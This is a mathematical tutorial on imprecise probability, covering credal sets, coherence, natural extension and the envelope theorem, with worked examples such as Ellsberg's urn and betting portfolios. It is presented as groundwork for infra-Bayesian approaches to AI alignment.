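# Imprecise Probability and Credal Sets as Preparation for Infra-Bayesianism

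## Sets of probabilities and why alignment researchers use them

Imprecise probability represents belief by a set of probability distributions instead of a single one. Statisticians, economists, engineers and philosophers use it when the evidence is too sparse or contradictory to support exact probabilities. Since 2020 it has also been used in AI alignment, the field that tries to ensure that AI systems do what people intend. Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel built on it to create infra-Bayesianism, a theory of how an agent can learn and act well in a world too complicated for the agent to describe in full.

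### Gambles and credal sets

The machinery starts from ordinary probability. There is a set Ω of possible outcomes, exactly one of which will happen. A probability distribution p gives each outcome ω a number p(ω) of at least 0, and these numbers add up to 1. A gamble is a bounded real-valued function f on Ω. Read f(ω) as the payoff if ω happens, in units that are all worth the same to whoever receives them. The expected value of f weights each payoff by its probability:

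E_p(f) = Σ p(ω) f(ω), with the sum running over all ω in Ω.

When Ω is infinite, an integral replaces the sum. If a gamble pays 1 when an event happens and 0 otherwise, its expected value is the probability of that event, so a theory of gambles also covers probabilities.

A credal set K is a nonempty, closed, convex set of distributions on Ω. Each distribution in K gives f an expected value. The lower expectation L(f) is the smallest of these values and the upper expectation U(f) is the largest. Either one determines the other, because U(f) = −L(−f). So the upper probability of an event A is 1 minus the lower probability of "not A".

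With only two outcomes, a credal set is an interval of probabilities. Kosoy gave the example of the interval from 0.3 to 0.45 in an interview with the alignment podcast AXRP (2021). An interval containing a single point is an ordinary probability. The interval from 0 to 1 is vacuous, so it contains every distribution and represents complete ignorance. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Imprecise Probabilities* (2014) uses two coins to show why the distinction is useful. One coin has come up heads in about half of a hundred tosses, and nobody has ever tossed the other. Someone with a single distribution will probably give heads a probability of 0.5 for both coins, which doesn't reflect the difference in evidence. A credal set can be the single point 0.5 for the tossed coin and the whole interval from 0 to 1 for the untossed one.

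Economists call the strange coin a case of ambiguity, or Knightian uncertainty, after the economist Frank Knight. These terms refer to uncertainty with no assigned probabilities. Most credal sets combine it with ordinary chance. Each member is a probability distribution, but the set doesn't specify how likely each member is to be the right one.

### Ellsberg's urn

The standard example comes from the decision theorist Daniel Ellsberg. An urn holds 90 balls, of which 30 are red and the other 60 are black or yellow in an unknown proportion. Someone draws one ball at random.

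Red has probability 30/90, or 1/3. Black and yellow share the remaining 2/3, so if black has probability b then yellow has 2/3 − b. Neither number can be negative, which forces b to lie between 0 and 2/3. Both ends are possible, since the urn may hold no black balls or no yellow ones. Writing each distribution in the order red, black, yellow, the credal set is

K = { (1/3, b, 2/3 − b) : 0 ≤ b ≤ 2/3 }.

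Four bets, each paying 1 if it wins and 0 if it loses, then have these values:

| Bet wins on | Expected value | Lower expectation | Upper expectation |
|---|---|---|---|
| red | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| black | b | 0 | 2/3 |
| red or yellow | 1 − b | 1/3 | 1 |
| black or yellow | 2/3 | 2/3 | 2/3 |

Many people would rather bet on red than on black, and on "black or yellow" than on "red or yellow". Someone who maximises expected value under a single distribution cannot have both preferences, because the first requires b < 1/3 and the second requires 2/3 > 1 − b, or b > 1/3. Ellsberg (1961), in *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms*, nevertheless called such behaviour deliberate and orderly, and argued that a simple decision rule can describe it. Maximin is one rule that does so here. It picks the option with the highest lower expectation. In the table, this means choosing red over black (1/3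 against 0) and "black or yellow" over "red or yellow" (2/3 against 1/3).

Lower expectations do not add up the way probabilities do. Black and yellow each have a lower probability of 0, but "black or yellow" has a lower probability of 2/3. For the same reason, a separate interval for each colour is a poorer description than the set K, because the intervals would allow black and yellow both to have probability 0, which K rules out.

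Researchers disagree about how common these preferences are. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy cites experiments that found them less often than textbooks suggest, and a proposal by Nabil Al-Najjar and Jonathan Weinstein that people are wary of ambiguous bets because, in real life, whoever offers a bet may have rigged it. The psychology matters little for a theory of how a machine ought to reason. The urn is useful because K records exactly what the urn's description supports, while a single distribution would have to add information that the description doesn't give.

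### Why the set is closed and convex

The urn contains a whole number of black balls, from 0 to 60, so there are only 61 possible distributions. K also includes all the distributions between these. A set is convex if it contains every mixture λp + (1 − λ)q of any two members p and q, with λ between 0 and 1, and closed if it contains the limit of every convergent sequence of its members.

Kosoy (2024), in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, gives the practical reason for filling the gaps. The expected value of a gamble under a mixture is the same mixture of the two expected values:

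E(f) under λp + (1 − λ)q = λE_p(f) + (1 − λ)E_q(f).

The expectation of f under a mixture of p and q lies between E_p(f) and E_q(f), so a mixture can never give a lower expectation than the worst distribution already in the set, and neither can a limit. The 61 urn compositions and the full segment K therefore give every gamble the same lower expectation, and someone who decides by lower expectations will make the same choices with either. Closedness also ensures that some member attains the minimum. If K left out b = 0, its members would give a bet on black expected values arbitrarily close to 0, but none would give exactly 0.

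Isaac Levi, the philosopher who named credal sets, had a different argument for convexity. For Levi, a set of distributions represents an unresolved conflict between them, and any weighted average is a possible resolution, so a person who is suspending judgement should not rule it out. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Historical appendix* finds this argument less than clear, and one difficulty is that mixing distributions can destroy a judgement they all share. Suppose that p treats events X and Y as independent with probability 1/3 each, and q treats them as independent with probability 2/3 each. Their equal mixture gives X and Y a probability of 1/2 each, but gives "X and Y" a probability of 5/18, when independence would require 1/4. Convexity does no harm when only the lower expectations of fixed gambles matter, but it can when independence is part of the belief.

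### A short history

John Maynard Keynes argued in 1921 that many probabilities have no numerical value and that some cannot even be ranked against each other. Zappia (2023), in *Keynes's Treatise on Probability at 100 Years*, reads these non-numerical probabilities as, in effect, intervals. In 1961 C. A. B. Smith took up Bruno de Finetti's account of probability as a betting rate, but let a person's rate for betting on an event differ from their rate for betting against it. Levi developed credal sets as a theory of rational belief from 1974 onwards. Peter Huber had meanwhile come to sets of distributions from robust statistics, which seeks procedures that work tolerably even when a small fraction of the data comes from an arbitrary source that the model ignores. Peter Walley's 1991 book *Statistical Reasoning with Imprecise Probabilities* brought much of this work together and made "imprecise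 probability" the usual name for it. Walley called a lower expectation a "lower prevision" and based his theory on coherence, a consistency condition on betting prices. Kosoy came to the subject from outside this tradition, and told AXRP of having read little about imprecise probability before thinking of infra-Bayesianism. This may partly explain why infra-Bayesian papers so often have their own names for old objects.

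### Learners that are smaller than their world

Kosoy and Appel started from a problem about learning. A Bayesian learner begins with a prior, which assigns a probability to each hypothesis on some list. Each hypothesis is a complete probability distribution over everything the learner might observe. If the true distribution is on the list with positive probability, however small, a theorem of David Blackwell and Lester Dubins guarantees that the learner's predictions will come to match it. The guarantee no longer applies if the true distribution is not on the list, a situation called nonrealizability.

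Brittany Gelb's *What is Inadequate about Bayesianism for AI Alignment* gives a simple example of how badly a learner can predict when its assumptions are false. The learner assumes that it is watching tosses of a coin with a fixed but unknown bias, and considers all biases equally likely. After s heads in n tosses, it gives heads a probability of (s + 1)/(n + 2) on the next toss. If the sequence really alternates between heads and tails, this probability approaches 1/2, which is wrong but tolerable. Suppose instead that the sequence is one head, two tails, four heads, eight tails and so on, with each run twice as long as the last. After the run of four heads, the learner has seen five heads in seven tosses, so it gives heads a probability of 6/9, or 2/3, but the next eight tosses are tails. The formula gives exactly 2/3 at the end of every run of heads, so the learner makes the same mistake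 forever.

A longer list of hypotheses would not ensure that the truth is on it. As Kosoy (2017) points out in *Forecasting using incomplete models*, a learner needs more computing power than any one of its hypotheses because it has to do computations with all of them. A learner in the physical world is also a small part of that world, so the world is more complex than the learner, and the learner is more complex than its hypotheses. No hypothesis on the list can therefore be both complete and true. The same problem arises in several cases that worry alignment researchers. An AI system that rewrites its own code needs a model of itself, and two systems that predict each other cannot both have perfect models. Researchers who hope to prove that a system will behave well cannot assume that the truth is on its list.

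A comment under Gelb's post objects that learning does not always require the ability to compute the truth. Suppose a hidden rule labels networks of points, either always with the size of the largest fully connected group or always with the size of the largest group with no connections. Both sizes are very hard to compute in general, but the learner can identify the rule with one query, by submitting a network of n points with every connection present and checking whether the label is n or 1. A reply in the same thread accepts the example but calls it contrived, arguing that nobody without near-total knowledge of the universe could write down a list of hypotheses that is feasible to learn from and also contains an exact description of the universe. That seems right to me in practice, though it is not a theorem.

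Diffractor and Vanessa (the forum names of Appel and Kosoy) propose letting a hypothesis describe only part of an environment. Their example in *Introduction To The Infra-Bayesianism Sequence* is an endless string of bits about which the learner believes only that every other bit is 0. The corresponding credal set contains every distribution that gives probability 1 to a 0 in positions 2, 4, 6 and so on. Mixtures and limits of such distributions have the same property, so the set is convex and closed. A gamble that pays 1 if bit 4 is 0 has a lower and an upper expectation of 1, while the same gamble on bit 3 has a lower expectation of 0 and an upper expectation of 1. The hypothesis remains true, and short enough for a small learner to store, even if the odd-numbered bits follow a pattern that no computer could produce.

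Daniel Filan, the host of AXRP, asked Kosoy why a Bayesian could not just average over all the distributions in the set. An average of distributions is a single distribution, so it makes definite predictions about the odd bits too. If it treats them as fair coin tosses, it will continue to do so even when every odd bit turns out to be 1. A more sophisticated average would capture that pattern and others like it, but any average the learner can compute is itself fairly simple, and the odd bits need not be. Kosoy attributes this problem to Bayesian agents' "dogmatic belief that the world has low computational complexity".

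Kosoy proved a theorem in 2017 that supports the alternative. Given a countable list of such partial hypotheses and some technical conditions, there is a forecaster whose predictions converge, with probability 1, to every hypothesis on the list that the true distribution satisfies. Several partial hypotheses can be true at once, unlike complete hypotheses. *Solomonoff Induction with Reflective Oracles* (2026) applies the idea to rules that only bound the probability of the next bit. However, the theorem doesn't help a learner whose list contains no hypothesis that is both true and informative, and it covers prediction, not action.

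Infra-Bayesianism extends the approach to agents that act. Each hypothesis is a credal set, or a generalisation of one called an infradistribution, rather than the single distribution a Bayesian would use. The agent has a prior over these hypotheses and chooses the policy whose lower expected utility, averaged over the prior, is highest.

Gelb shows the difference this can make with a betting game. Two unrelated yes-or-no questions each have an even chance of the answer "yes". Omega, a very good predictor, knows the answers and picks which question to ask. The player may answer or decline, winning 1.1 for a right answer and losing 1 for a wrong one. Bob, a Bayesian, has a single distribution over the answers and Omega's choice. Whichever question Omega asks, that distribution must give either "yes" or "no" a probability of at least 1/2, so Bob expects to gain at least 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1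 = 0.05 by answering, and he plays. But Omega has predicted his answer to each question and asks one he will get wrong, if there is one. Bob wins only when he would be right about both, which happens a quarter of the time, so his true expected value is 0.25 × 1.1 − 0.75 × 1 = −0.475 per round. He could avoid the loss by believing that his answer affects the truth, but that would be an odd belief. Ingrid, the infra-Bayesian player, has a credal set that contains every way Omega might choose the question. For any plan of answers, some member of the set makes the expected value negative, while declining is worth 0 under every member, so she declines.

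## Checking betting prices for consistency and extending them

The credal sets in the examples so far came from complete descriptions of an urn or a game. Usually a person has only a few judgements, such as "rain is at least 30% likely", and has to work out what they imply. Walley's theory turns each judgement into a price for a gamble. One calculation then checks that nobody can exploit the prices, and another extends them to every other gamble.

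### Acceptable gambles and buying prices

Walley read the lower expectation L(f) as the highest price at which a person would buy f. A buyer who pays α for f holds the gamble f − α, so L(f) is the supremum of the numbers α for which the buyer accepts f − α. The buyer is committed to every price below L(f), but not necessarily to L(f) itself. The upper expectation U(f) is the lowest selling price. Selling f for β has the same effect as buying −f for −β, which gives the earlier formula U(f) = −L(−f).

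De Finetti required each person to name a single price and to buy or sell at it on demand. Imprecise probability allows separate buying and selling prices, which Wheeler illustrates in *A Gentle Approach to Imprecise Probability* with a contract that pays 1 euro if some event happens. A person might buy it for up to 0.30 euros and sell it for 0.70 or more, but they don't have to do either at prices in between.

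Behind the prices lies a set D of gambles that the person would accept. Quaeghebeur (2026), in *Imprecise probability foundations*, gives four axioms for it:

1. If f is negative for every outcome, then f is not in D.
2. If f is never negative, then f is in D.
3. If f is in D and λ > 0, then λf is in D.
4. If f and g are in D, then f + g is in D.

The first two hold whatever the person believes. The last two generate new acceptable gambles from old ones and make D a convex cone. Acceptable gambles are also called "desirable", and authors disagree about the borderline cases. For instance, de Cooman's *A gentle introduction to imprecise probability models* leaves the zero gamble out of D. These differences matter mostly when someone later conditions on an event of probability zero.

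Gambles can express judgements that lower probabilities can't. The gamble 1_A pays 1 if A happens and 0 otherwise. Judging that A is at least twice as probable as B means accepting 1_A − 2·1_B plus any positive amount, however small. De Cooman points out that lower and upper probabilities for A and B separately can't express this judgement.

### Finding a sure loss

Suppose that a bettor has stated lower expectations for the gambles f₁, …, fₙ. An opponent may now choose a stake λᵢ of at least 0 for each one and sell it to the bettor at the stated price. The prices avoid sure loss if, for every choice of stakes,

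max over ω of Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] ≥ 0.

In other words, at least one outcome must leave the bettor no worse off. Take three outcomes a, b and c, and suppose that the bettor gives them lower probabilities of 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3. The opponent sells one bet on each:

| Bet | if a | if b | if c |
|---|---|---|---|
| on a, for 0.5 | 0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |
| on b, for 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.6 | −0.4 |
| on c, for 0.3 | −0.3 | −0.3 | 0.7 |
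| total | −0.2 | −0.2 | −0.2 |

The bettor has paid 1.2 for a package that always pays 1, and so loses 0.2 whatever happens. The loss remains certain if each price is lowered very slightly so that the bettor is strictly committed to buying.

If the three prices are lowered to 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, the same package costs 0.8 and always pays 1. The opponent could choose other stakes, but a single probability distribution shows that no nonnegative stakes guarantee a loss. If a, b and c have probabilities 0.4, 0.35 and 0.25, each of the three bets has a positive expected value at its price. Any combination with nonnegative stakes then has an expected value of at least 0, so it can't lose money on every outcome.

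This method always works when there are finitely many outcomes and gambles. Nakharutai, Troffaes and Caiado (2018), in *Improved linear programming methods for checking avoiding sure loss*, set up the search for a losing combination as a linear program, meaning the optimisation of a linear function under linear constraints. Every linear program is paired with another, called its dual, which here is a search for a distribution under which all the accepted bets have nonnegative expected value. Exactly one of the two searches succeeds, and the list of bets or distribution it finds proves the answer. On large random problems, their improved version of one standard algorithm, the primal-dual method, ran at least three times faster than the alternatives they tested.

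Bookmakers face the same problem when they sell bets. At odds of 3/4, a customer who stakes 4 and wins gets the stake back plus 3, so a ticket that pays 1 costs 4/7. Nakharutai, Caiado and Troffaes (2019), in *Evaluating betting odds and free coupons using desirability*, consider odds of 3/4 for a win, 13/5 for a draw and 16/5 for a loss. The three tickets cost 4/7 + 5/18 + 5/21, or about 1.087, and exactly one of them will pay 1, so the bookmaker avoids sure loss. The actual market odds they examined also avoided sure loss, but some of the free coupons that bookmakers give new customers to bet with created one. They used the dual program to find which bets a customer should place to collect the money.

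### Finding an incoherent price

Suppose that the bettor with lower probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2 adds a fourth judgement, that "a or b" has a lower probability of 0.5. There is still no sure loss, because the distribution above gives "a or b" a probability of 0.75. But the bettor will buy a bet on a for 0.3 and a bet on b for 0.3, and together these are a bet on "a or b" for 0.6. So 0.5 isn't the bettor's highest buying price for "a or b".

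Coherence excludes this kind of mistake. It requires that for every choice of gambles f₀, f₁, …, fₙ from the list and stakes λ₀, λ₁, …, λₙ of at least 0,

max over ω of { Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] − λ₀ [f₀(ω) − L(f₀)] } ≥ 0,

with the sum running from 1 to n. Setting λ₀ = 0 gives back the condition for avoiding sure loss. In the example, let f₁ and f₂ be the bets on a and b, let f₀ be the bet on "a or b", and make every stake 1. The payoffs cancel and leave −0.3 − 0.3 + 0.5 = −0.1 for every outcome, so the prices are incoherent. Pelessoni and Vicig (2009), in *Williams coherence and beyond*, describe the condition as a restriction on de Finetti's. De Finetti's opponent can make the bettor sell any number of gambles at their stated prices, while here the bettor sells at most one.

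Raising the fourth number to any value from 0.6 to 0.8 makes it coherent with the other three. Above 0.8, the bettor faces a sure loss again, because they would pay more than 0.8 for "a or b" and 0.2 for c. Pelessoni and Vicig note that the coherent prices for one additional gamble always form a closed interval like this.

Incoherence is harder to see when the gambles are not bets on events. Miranda's *A survey of the theory of coherent lower previsions* gives the example of Jack, a game-show contestant who draws a ball from an urn. One prize pays 10,000 euros for green, 5,000 for red and nothing for black. A second pays nothing for green, 5,000 for red and 9,000 for black. Jack would pay up to 5,000 for the first prize and would sell the second only for more than 6,000. Buying the first prize for 5,000 changes his wealth by 5,000 for green, 0 for red and −5,000 for black. Selling the second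 for 5,000 would change it by 5,000, 0 and −4,000, which is never worse. Since Jack accepts the first deal, he should also sell the second prize for anything above 5,000, so his prices are incoherent.

If L is defined for all gambles, nobody has to check every combination. L is coherent exactly when it satisfies three axioms, for all gambles f and g and all λ > 0:

1. L(f) ≥ min f.
2. L(λf) = λL(f), which is positive homogeneity.
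3. L(f + g) ≥ L(f) + L(g), which is superadditivity.

When Ω is infinite, an infimum replaces the minimum. The first holds because nobody can lose by paying min f for f. The second is the scaling axiom for D, expressed in prices. The third holds because buying f and g separately is one way of buying f + g. The sum may carry less risk than its parts, as with the bets on black and yellow in Ellsberg's urn.

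Other properties follow. If f ≥ g everywhere, then L(f) ≥ L(g) + L(f − g) ≥ L(g), since f − g is never negative. Adding a constant μ to a gamble raises its price by μ. And L(f) can't exceed U(f), because L(f) + L(−f) ≤ L(0) = 0.

### Natural extension as a linear program

Suppose that someone now offers the bettor a gamble f that pays 10 if a happens, 0 if b happens and 5 if c happens. The bettor has no stated price for it, only the lower probabilities 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2. The natural extension E(f) is the highest price that these judgements justify:

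E(f) = sup over stakes λᵢ ≥ 0 of min over ω of { f(ω) − Σ λᵢ [fᵢ(ω) − L(fᵢ)] }.

The formula reflects the idea that the bettor should accept f − α if it pays at least as much in every outcome as some combination of bets already accepted. If the original prices avoid sure loss, E is the smallest coherent lower expectation that is at least as high as all of them. It leaves coherent prices unchanged and raises incoherent ones, so it would correct the 0.5 for "a or b" to 0.6.

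By a result called the envelope theorem, E(f) is also the smallest expected value of f under any distribution that satisfies the stated bounds. That version is easier to solve by hand. Write p, q and r for the probabilities of a, b and c:

minimise 10p + 0q + 5r, subject to p ≥ 0.3, q ≥ 0.3, r ≥ 0.2 and p + q + r = 1.

The three bounds add up to 0.8 and contribute 10 × 0.3 + 5 × 0.2 = 4 to the expected value of f. The remaining 0.2 of probability can go anywhere. Putting it all on b, where f pays nothing, gives the distribution (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) and the minimum expected value, 4. Putting it all on a gives (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) and the maximum, 6. So the bettor should pay up to 4 for f and sell it for anything above 6.

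The dual program finds the same lower price from the bets. Let x, y and z be the stakes on a, b and c. The condition that f − α pays at least as much as the accepted bets becomes simpler with the substitution γ = α − 0.3x − 0.3y − 0.2z, a trick that de Cooman uses in a similar example:

maximise γ + 0.3x + 0.3y + 0.2z, subject to x + γ ≤ 10, y + γ ≤ 0, z + γ ≤ 5 and x, y, z ≥ 0.

Since y can't be negative, γ can't be positive. For any such γ, the best stakes are as large as the constraints allow: x = 10 − γ, y = −γ and z = 5 − γ. The objective is then 4 + 0.2γ, which is highest at γ = 0. The solution is x = 10, y = 0 and z = 5, with a value of 4.

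This is a shopping list. Ten bets on a at 0.3 each cost 3, five bets on c at 0.2 each cost 1, and together they pay exactly what f pays:

| Transaction | if a | if b | if c |
|---|---|---|---|
| buy 10 bets on a for 3 | 7 | −3 | −3 |
| buy 5 bets on c for 1 | −1 | −1 | 4 |
| total | 6 | −4 | 1 |
| buy f for 4 | 6 | −4 | 1 |

The bettor had agreed to buy f for 4 without knowing it. The upper price can also be matched by a portfolio of bets. Selling f for 6 changes the bettor's wealth by −4, 6 or 1, depending on the outcome, and buying ten bets on b for a total of 3 and five bets on c for a total of 1 has the same effect.

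A portfolio proves that the bettor should pay at least a certain amount for f, and a distribution that satisfies the bounds proves that the judgements can't justify paying more than f's expected value under it. If the two amounts are equal, the portfolio and the distribution are each optimal for their own program. A reader who can find such a pair for a small problem understands most of what natural extension does.

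De Cooman uses the method to bound the probabilities of "A and B" and "A or B" when nothing is known about how events A and B are related. If A has a lower probability of 0.7 and B has a lower probability of 0.6, then "A and B" has a lower probability of 0.7 + 0.6 − 1 = 0.3, and "A or B" has a lower probability of 0.7, the larger of the two starting values. A single probability for "A and B" would need a further assumption, such as independence.

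The same lectures compare these ideas to logic. Avoiding sure loss corresponds to consistency, coherence to a set of statements that already contains everything it implies, and natural extension to deduction. Prices that incur a sure loss correspond to a contradiction, from which anything follows in classical logic. With the prices 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3, each copy of the losing package raises the justified price of any gamble by 0.2, and there is no limit on the stakes. As Miranda notes, the natural extension of prices that incur a sure loss is infinite for every gamble, so we have to check for sure loss before computing it.

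### What the betting argument proves

If a person will buy at the stated prices, in any quantities and combinations, an opponent can guarantee a profit from them exactly when the prices fail the first test. The argument doesn't show whether the prices fit the evidence. Miranda separates the internal rationality of a set of judgements from its agreement with the evidence, and treats coherence as necessary but not sufficient for rationality.

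Coherence also has weaker support than avoiding sure loss. If a bettor says 0.5 for "a or b" when their other commitments imply 0.6, nobody can exploit them. They have only overlooked a consequence of those commitments, so their stated price misdescribes their position more than it puts them at risk.

The argument also does not rule out missing a sure gain. Wheeler's contract has a buying price of 0.30 and a selling price of 0.70. Suppose a second contract pays 1 euro if the event does not happen. Its highest buying price is also 0.30. A person offered each contract separately for 0.40 may refuse both, although the pair would cost 0.80 and certainly pay 1. Wheeler accepts that a rational person may forgo a sure gain like this. A critic can reasonably ask why a sure loss should be irrational when a missed sure gain is not. The reply is that the theory's obligation applies to whatever is on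 offer, so a person who can buy the pair as a package for 0.80 must buy it.

### Linear utility and combined bets

The axioms of scaling and adding assume that payoffs are in units of constant value. Money doesn't meet this assumption, since someone may happily risk 10 euros on a bet but refuse to risk their house at the same odds. One reply is to keep the stakes small compared with the person's wealth, which is why Miranda gives Jack 50,000 euros before the game starts. Another is to pay in lottery tickets, each giving an extra 1% chance of winning a fixed prize. Every ticket has the same value to someone who maximises expected utility.

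Miranda and Zaffalon (2022), in *Nonlinear desirability theory*, object that this only moves the assumption, because people violate expected utility itself. They cite a 1953 paradox from the economist Maurice Allais. In a common version, many people prefer a sure million to a lottery with a 10% chance of five million, an 89% chance of one million and a 1% chance of nothing. Many of them also prefer a 10% chance of five million to an 11% chance of one million. If u is the utility of money in millions, the first choice requires 0.11u(1) > 0.10u(5) + 0.01u(0) and the second requires the reverse inequality, so no utility function allows both.

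Their solution is to replace scaling and adding with any rule for deriving acceptable gambles from others, as long as it behaves like deduction. The rule must keep the gambles the person already accepts, must not yield less when given more, and must add nothing new when applied a second time. This allows Allais's choices, but a weak enough rule hardly constrains anyone. One of their example rules derives only gambles that pay at least as much as a single accepted gamble. Under that rule, the prices 0.5, 0.4 and 0.3 incur no sure loss, because the bettor never agreed to take the three bets together.

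*Function-coherent gambles* (Wheeler, 2025) keeps more of the original theory. It converts payoffs into utilities with an increasing function u, combines them, and converts the result back, so f and g combine to give u⁻¹(λu(f) + μu(g)). When u leaves payoffs unchanged, this is the original theory. The paper also states a theorem that a single linear functional then determines which gambles are acceptable, but this can't be right in general. Someone with linear utility who knows nothing about which outcome will occur accepts only gambles that never lose, and no single weighting of the outcomes picks out exactly those gambles. That requires a set of weightings, as in the original theory.

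Pelessoni and Vicig discuss a third option, centered convexity, which has uses in measuring financial risk. It has the same formula as coherence, but the stakes of the gambles bought must add up to the stake of the one sold, and the zero gamble must have price 0. The price per unit can then fall as the stake grows but cannot rise, so a person could pay 4 for f and only 7 for 2f.

Willingness to combine bets is a separate assumption, and it is reasonable only if the bettor is cautious. In the a, b, c example, the upper probabilities are 0.5, 0.5 and 0.4. Someone who bought all three bets at those prices would pay 1.4 for a package worth 1, so they would be foolish to accept every combination of bets they liked individually. A bettor who pays only the lower expectations of a credal set avoids this loss, because superadditivity makes the lower expectation of a combination at least the sum of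 the lower expectations of its parts.

Infra-Bayesian texts reach the same mathematics without betting by defining L(f) as the smallest expected value of f over a credal set. The three axioms then follow from short calculations. An average of payoffs is never below the smallest payoff, multiplying f by λ multiplies every expected value by λ, and the minimum of a sum is at least the sum of the minima. Doubts about whether people would combine bets don't affect this derivation, but it doesn't explain why an agent should care about the worst case. Infra-Bayesians appeal instead to the guarantees they can prove about an agent that does. Their infradistributions also relax the second axiom. Some add a fixed amount to an expected value, and doubling f doesn't double that amount, so L remains concave but need not be positively homogeneous.

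## Converting between lower expectations and convex sets

A coherent lower expectation, which gives a price for every gamble, can describe the same belief as a credal set, which is a collection of distributions. It is easier to ask a person for prices, but a set is easier to draw and compute with. Infra-Bayesian proofs often switch between the two forms, so a reader needs to be able to convert in both directions.

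### The envelope theorem

Going from a credal set K to prices takes one minimisation per gamble: L(f) is the smallest E_p(f) for p in K. To go the other way, keep every distribution under which no gamble is worth less than its price:

M(L) = { p : E_p(f) ≥ L(f) for every gamble f }.

By the envelope theorem, each conversion undoes the other. Minimizing expectations over M(L) recovers L if L is coherent, and converting K to a lower expectation and back recovers K if K is closed and convex. Coherent lower expectations on all gambles therefore correspond one to one with credal sets.

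The bettor in the last section, whose lower probabilities for a, b and c were 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, has 0.2 of probability to spare. The credal set is a triangle, with one corner for each outcome that could receive all of it:

| Spare 0.2 goes to | Corner | Expected value of (10, 0, 5) |
|---|---|---|
| a | (0.5, 0.3, 0.2) | 6 |
| b | (0.3, 0.5, 0.2) | 4 |
| c | (0.3, 0.3, 0.4) | 5 |

Every other member is a mixture of the corners, so the lower expectation of any gamble is the smallest of its expected values at the corners. Since the worst case puts the spare probability on the outcome that pays least, there is also a formula:

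L(f) = 0.3f(a) + 0.3f(b) + 0.2f(c) + 0.2 min f.

This formula is enough to recover the triangle. It gives bets on a, b and c prices of 0.3, 0.3 and 0.2, so every distribution in M(L) must satisfy the three original bounds. No other gamble adds a constraint, because a distribution that meets the bounds has 0.2 of its probability left over, which contributes at least 0.2 min f to the expectation of f however it is divided among the outcomes. Bets on events are not always enough to determine a credal set. Miranda notes that a coherent lower probability usually has infinitely many coherent extensions to gambles, which is why the theorem needs prices for gambles.

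### Where the separating hyperplane enters

Quaeghebeur draws the distributions on three outcomes as the points of a triangle whose corners each give one outcome probability 1. The distributions that give a gamble the same expected value lie on a straight line, and the lines for different values are parallel. As the value for the gamble (10, 0, 5) falls from 6, the line moves across the bettor's smaller triangle and last touches it at (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), where the value is 4. With more outcomes the lines become planes and then hyperplanes, each still determined by a gamble and a value.

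The last section showed that the minimum over a credal set is coherent. The rest of the proof uses the geometric theorem that if a point lies outside a closed convex set, some hyperplane separates them.

Suppose q is not in K. By the separating hyperplane theorem, some gamble f is worth less under q than under any member of K, so E_q(f) < L(f) and q is not in M(L). For instance, (0.6, 0.2, 0.2) is outside the bettor's set because the bet on b is worth 0.2 under that distribution, which is below its price of 0.3. Every member of K belongs to M(L), so the two sets are equal. If K were not closed and convex, M(L) would be the smallest closed convex set containing it.

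It remains to show that for every gamble f, some distribution in M(L) gives it an expected value of L(f) and no more. When Ω is finite, the argument goes as follows:

1. Let D contain every gamble g with L(g) ≥ 0. Coherence makes D a closed convex cone that contains every gamble that never loses.
2. The gamble f − L(f) has price 0, so it belongs to D. If we subtract any positive amount from it, it no longer does. It is therefore on the boundary of D.
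3. Some hyperplane passes through this boundary point and has all of D on one side. Since D is a cone, the hyperplane also passes through the origin. It gives each outcome a weight w(ω), with Σ w(ω)g(ω) ≥ 0 for all g in D and equality for f − L(f).
4. No weight is negative, because D contains the gamble that pays 1 on a single outcome and nothing elsewhere. Dividing the weights by their sum turns them into a distribution p.
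5. For every gamble g, the gamble g − L(g) is in D, so E_p(g) ≥ L(g). This puts p in M(L), and the equality in step 3 gives E_p(f) = L(f).

For the gamble (10, 0, 5), the boundary point is (6, −4, 1) and the weights are (0.3, 0.5, 0.2), which give that point an expectation of 1.8 − 2 + 0.2 = 0. When Ω is infinite, the Hahn–Banach theorem supplies the hyperplanes, but it then matters which probabilities we allow and what "closed" means, as the next section explains. Miranda warns that the correspondence can fail for Walley's conditional lower expectations.

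One of Miranda's examples shows how easily a set can come out too small. Jack, the game-show contestant, would pay up to 5,000 euros for his first prize (10,000, 5,000 and 0 for green, red and black) and up to 4,000 for his second (0, 5,000 and 9,000). Miranda lists the twelve possible compositions of a ten-ball urn that fit these prices and takes M(L) to be their convex hull, the smallest convex set containing them. But the distribution (5/9, 0, 4/9) also fits, because it makes the prizes worth about 5,556 and exactly 4,000. It isn't in the hull, since no composition on the list has more than five green balls. The hull is too small because the list relies on the urn holding ten balls, which can't be inferred from the prices. The two sets give the same lower expectations for Jack's two prizes, but the upper probability of green is 5/9 on M(L) and only 1/2 on the hull.

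### Sets of a-measures

Infra-Bayesianism needs a larger class of sets because of how its agents update on observations, which a later section covers. In place of distributions, these sets contain a-measures. An a-measure is a pair (m, b), where m gives each outcome a nonnegative weight and b is a number of at least 0, called the offset. Its value for a gamble f is

m(f) + b, where m(f) = Σ m(ω)f(ω).

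The weights don't have to add up to 1. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026), in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, write m as λμ, where μ is an ordinary distribution and λ is the total mass. A distribution is an a-measure with λ = 1 and b = 0. A set H of a-measures then has a lower expectation just as a credal set does:

h(f) = inf over (m, b) in H of m(f) + b.

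Here is an example with two outcomes, 0 and 1. Let H contain the a-measure with weights (1, 0) and offset 0, the one with weights (0, 1/2) and offset 1/2, and all their mixtures. Then

h(f) = min( f(0), f(1)/2 + 1/2 ).

Under h, the gamble (1, 0), which pays 1 on outcome 0 and nothing on outcome 1, has the value min(1, 0.5) = 0.5. Half of that gamble, (0.5, 0), also has the value min(0.5, 0.5) = 0.5. A coherent lower expectation would give half the gamble half the value, 0.25, so no credal set represents h.

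Superadditivity fails too. Two copies of (0.5, 0) have a combined value of 1 when we evaluate them separately, but their sum has a value of only 0.5. What remains is concavity, which means that for any λ between 0 and 1,

h(λf + (1 − λ)g) ≥ λh(f) + (1 − λ)h(g).

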